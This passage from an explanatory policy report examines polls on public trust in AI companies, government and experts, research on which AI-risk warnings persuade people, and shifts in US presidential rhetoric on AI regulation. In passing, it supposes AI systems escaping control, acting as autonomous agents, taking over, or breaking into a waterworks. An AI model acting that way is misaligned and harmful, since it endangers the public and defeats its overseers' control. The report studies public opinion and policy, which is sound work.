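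If Congress overrode state AI laws before passing its own, developers would no longer have to send California their incident reports, and no federal law would require them instead. Congress could avoid this by enacting national reporting duties first, or in the same bill, as the draft Great American AI Act would do. A company that mainly wants uniform rules should be willing to accept New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere. Leading the Future asks for rules that are both uniform and light, so it is unclear from its campaign which of the two its donors would give up.

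## Public trust and pressure on governments

An official deciding what to do about Pellman's note will hear from lobbyists but may also wonder what voters want. If the test result became public, people who drink the water would have to decide whether to believe it and whether they wanted the government to step in. Someone could believe the warning and still expect officials to make things worse. Pellman's engineer needs a different kind of trust in the authorities, because she will report to them only if she thinks they will protect her and take the danger seriously.

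People who lose trust in Pellman may be more willing to support a safety law, but they may also assume that Pellman's own warning is an advertisement.

### Whom Americans trust

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in September 2026. Four other surveys compared companies with other institutions, including Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The polling company YouGov conducted the third for Anthropic (2026), questioning almost 52,000 people in late 2025. Morning Consult questioned 1,501 people for the fourth, Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), which the network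 released on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

| Survey | Question | AI companies | Government | Independent scientists or experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? | 15% | 20% (federal) | 43% |
| Washington AI Network, May 2026 | Whom do you trust "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI? | 13% (chief executives, "a lot" only) | 36% (Congress) | 54% |
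| Verasight, June 2026 | Whom do you trust more to judge a model's safety? | 14% (Anthropic) | 30% | – |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Which three would you most trust to regulate AI? | 21% | 33% (a new federal agency) | 48% |

The questions differ too much to compare percentages between rows, but wherever experts were an option, they ranked first, followed by government, with companies last. Anthropic's commercial interest is not an obvious reason to doubt its survey, because the company published a result that ranked its own industry last.

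The order can change when pollsters ask about something other than decisions and rules. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans trusted AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly. They may think companies are more competent with the technology but still not want them to judge their own products.

Americans also doubt that the government would regulate AI well. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Good Morning America reported that the figure rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. A Republican president replaced a Democratic one during that time, so confidence in a regulator may depend heavily on who is in charge of it.

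Yet in October, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), a report on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people. These answers are compatible because people can want more regulation without thinking highly of the government.

No published survey shows how much AI staff trust the authorities they might report to, though AIWI's survey may eventually do so. Surveys of the public are a poor substitute, because an engineer cares less about regulators in general than about whether the office receiving her report will protect her identity and understand a test log. In Beri and Baker's cases from older industries, doubt that anyone would act on a report was about as common as fear of retaliation.

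### Trust and support for regulation

People who distrust AI companies might want more regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) looked for this link in the mid-2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 US adults. They measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans. They estimated how this support varied with each kind of trust among people who were otherwise similar, including in other kinds of trust.

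The table shows how much support changed when one kind of trust was one standard deviation higher. The changes are also in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

| Higher trust in | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| AI systems | −0.37 | −0.39 |

People thus wanted less regulation if they trusted companies and more if they trusted the government. But the finding about government is less certain. Two of the three questions behind it asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, not whether people trust them. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the estimates fell to 0.09. Without adjustment for other differences between people, those who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28.

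The sign can change this way because people who trust one institution tend to trust others. In an invented example, 80 of the 100 people who trust AI companies also trust the government, compared with 20 of the 100 who do not trust them.

| Support for slowing AI | Trust the government | Do not trust the government |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI companies | 40% of 80 people | 30% of 20 people |
| Do not trust AI companies | 80% of 20 people | 70% of 80 people |
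| Everyone | 48% | 62% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that people who trust the government are either more or less likely than others to support slowing AI. They are 10 points more likely in each of the first two rows, but 14 points less likely overall, because most of them also trust the companies.

Even the adjusted figures do not establish cause and effect. Trust in companies may lead people to oppose regulation, but people who already dislike regulation may also look for reasons to trust the companies. A frightening news story may make people both distrust companies and want a ban. When Bullock and colleagues also compared people who thought AI equally risky, the link between trust in companies and opposition to bans disappeared. This would happen whether distrust made people fearful or fear made them distrustful, and they say they could not test causes with these data. An experiment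 could test them, for instance by telling a random half of the participants that a company had hidden a danger and then asking everyone about regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not find the same links in a larger survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, published in July 2026 in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government was significantly related to support for regulating AI. One reason may be that they asked whether AI requires regulation at all, whereas Bullock and colleagues asked about slowdowns and bans. Someone who trusts OpenAI might accept inspections but oppose a ban. The studies also covered different countries and years. In both, people who thought AI was riskier wanted more regulation.

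Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety over innovation, a gap about four times as large as the other two. The preference for safety was clear in every country except China, where it was too weak to rule out chance.

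Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the proposals, so their experiment shows that a focus on safety made people more likely to prefer a proposal. They did not vary trust, so the experiment cannot show its effects. People with high incomes, university education and senior jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Many officials and company executives belong to this group, so they may underestimate how much safety matters to everyone else.

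### Which warnings persuade people

Researchers can test whether a company's name weakens a warning by showing people the same kind of warning from different sources. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes such an experiment from April 2026. Each of 635 Chinese adults spent 40 seconds reading a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post described either a visible or an invisible AI risk, and its source was an AI, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or well-known science commentators. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. They also reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading.

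Zhang published the data in June with a description of the design but no findings. The experiment combined two kinds of risk with six sources, which left only about 53 readers per version, so it can reliably detect only fairly large differences between versions (roughly half a standard deviation). It measured beliefs and feelings, not whether people wanted the government to act. Chinese readers may not react to a company or a government as Americans would.

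*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, reports the most relevant results on company warnings. In late July, Engagious played messages about AI risk to separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part. One message cited warnings from the company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

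Engagious ran new groups in August, replacing the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had not heard of the breach, and many were horrified by it. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that fears people had dismissed as conjecture now seemed real.

This is plausible but weak evidence. Engagious did not report the number of participants or their scores. It did not randomly assign participants to hear about either the executives or the breach, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. The August script, for example, acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made listeners more receptive. The summary is also about finding a message that wins support for regulation, so it is closer to advice for campaigners than to a neutral test.

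If incidents persuade people better than executives do, delays in disclosing them cause political as well as practical harm. A company can keep warning about AI in general while concealing a breach that would make the public believe those warnings.

Some critics of the companies worry instead that dramatic talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as discrimination. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which still worried them more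 than catastrophe did.

So a company that warns about extinction is probably not distracting the public from its chatbot's current faults, at least not through headlines alone. But years of news coverage could have effects that a short experiment would miss. The experiment also measured what worries people, which may differ from what politicians and journalists have time for.

Worry does not always lead to action either. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, who work for advocacy and communications groups, suggest this was because people avoid thinking about death and have no personal experience of an AI takeover.

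In November 2025, they saw no strong evidence that public concern about extinction was growing. By September 2026, Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. A warning that criminals could use Pellman's model to poison a water supply might therefore worry more people than a warning about a model escaping.

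### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On September 14, 2026, President Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed fears that AI would destroy the world, comparing them to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He also said that he himself was enough of a guardrail against rogue AI and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

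Within weeks his position softened. On September 29 he signed the White House accord with AI companies. On October 4 he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). His administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the name does not mean that he had accepted the fears he had mocked.

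In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In two months he had gone from denying the danger to accepting company promises and a task force.

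In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further and introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban on precursor traits would cover systems that already exist.

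The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

Public opinion gives the bill some support. When Quinnipiac asked what US companies should do, 30% of respondents chose the option closest to the bill's pause, which was to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Another 47% chose to slow down.

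### Why the president's tone changed

Public opinion of AI had changed little when the president softened his position. In February, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. A different poll in late September put the figure at 64% (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac also found little change since March in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

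AI did become a higher priority for people compared with other issues. Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Trippenbach and colleagues argue, citing earlier research, that officials follow public opinion mainly on issues that people consider important, and otherwise respond more to elites and institutions. If so, a rise in priority would do more than a rise in concern to offset the influence of lobbyists. But 61% chose inflation and the cost of living in October, so few votes may have depended on AI alone.

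The president had an electoral reason to soften his position before the midterms on November 3. Labow reports that only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI and that 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. Neither party had much of an advantage on AI, with 23% trusting Democrats more, 21% trusting Republicans more and 39% trusting neither. The president rejected robust regulation two weeks after the election, which fits this explanation. But in December the White House still set deadlines for companies to hire auditors.

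Voters who wanted more regulation may have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills. In Anthropic's survey, 64% worried about job losses, the most common fear in every state. In the University of Southern California survey, 78% wanted more regulation of data centres and 76% wanted more regulation of AI. The president's complaint about a conspiracy also mentioned data centres. In Navigator Research's October poll, 44% put safety and security among their top two concerns, ahead of the economy at 35%. However, the safety and security category combined scams and cyberattacks with threats to humanity.

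A politician could satisfy voters with benefits such as cheaper electricity, which would not make AI models any safer or stop one from breaking into a waterworks. In the Washington AI Network's poll, 47% opposed a data centre in their community and 34% supported one. Opposition fell to 24% after respondents heard about a package of benefits that included lower electricity bills and 500 local jobs.

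The incidents of 2026 could explain the change, since some reached the public and AI's priority in the polls rose fastest after news of the Hugging Face breach. The German wiki story, the Medicare breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic all became news in September, so the polls cannot separate their effects from one another or from those of the president's posts.

Other warnings, including the cryptographic findings, reached officials in private. If VandeHei's account of the NSA's work is right, officials were already acting on AI risk while the president was publicly calling it a hoax. The president's choice of the director of national intelligence to lead the task force also suggests that security concerns were important.

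The accord came 15 days after the president's "hoax" posts. Agreeing on commitments with several companies usually takes longer than that, so White House staff had probably started work before he wrote them. His posts may have been a poor guide to what his government was doing. Dated drafts of the accord would show whether the work began before AI rose in the polls, and notes of meetings with companies would show who asked for the accord.

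Voters' concern probably made it easier for the president to change his tone, but there is no good public evidence that it caused the change. The result also suited the companies fairly well, since they got voluntary commitments rather than binding safety standards. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans said they would support such standards even if these slowed development.

A president's statements can also affect whether staff report risks. An engineer who reads the president's claim that AI warnings are part of a conspiracy has reason to doubt that a federal office will welcome hers, even if the specialists there would take it seriously. She might report to a state attorney general instead, or not report at all.

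### How distrust changes a warning's effect

*"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the president asked in a September post why the heads of AI companies would ever want to be regulated. Many voters have similar suspicions. In June, only 9% told Verasight that AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Many people may therefore suspect a company of promoting its own interests even when it reports a real danger.

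Yet people who doubt the companies' motives can still want the rules. In the same poll, 89% said companies should have to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 81% wanted the government to be able to block a risky release. In the first round of Engagious' focus groups, participants supported six policies, including mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

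The two effects of distrust could cancel out. Suppose that 60% of people who trust Pellman believe its warning, and 40% of those believers want a binding rule as a result. Among people who distrust Pellman, 30% believe the warning, but 80% of those believers want a rule as a result. In both groups, the warning leads 24% of people to want a rule. These figures are invented, and no study has yet measured both belief in a warning and the resulting support for a rule in the same people.

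Heavy users of AI trust AI companies more than the general public does, but most still want more regulation. People who use AI several times a day trust an AI chief executive over Congress by 44% to 34%, according to the Washington AI Network, whereas the general public prefers Congress. Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all adults. Greater trust in companies therefore seems to reduce demand for regulation only slightly, but this is partial evidence because heavy users also differ from other people in age, income and many other ways.

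Distrust therefore seems likely to weaken a particular company's warning more than it weakens support for regulation in general. It may weaken an employee's warning less, because an employee has little to gain from frightening people about her employer's product. Zhang's experiment did not test this, because none of its six sources was an employee.

The public trusts independent experts most, which makes them the obvious choice to confirm a company's warning, but they often depend on the company's goodwill for access to the model, as METR does. Government confirmation may not convince everyone either. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that only 16% of Americans have much trust in federal information about health care, down from 26% in 2024, and there is no obvious reason to expect much more trust in federal information about AI.

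Public pressure is also slow and general, whereas a warning about a model can be urgent and technical. Voters played no part in getting the cryptographic findings to specialists who understood them. Pellman plans to launch in five weeks, and the official cannot decide whether to ask for a delay from a poll showing that 76% of Americans want more regulation. The poll might make the official less afraid of the lobbyists who will complain about a delay.
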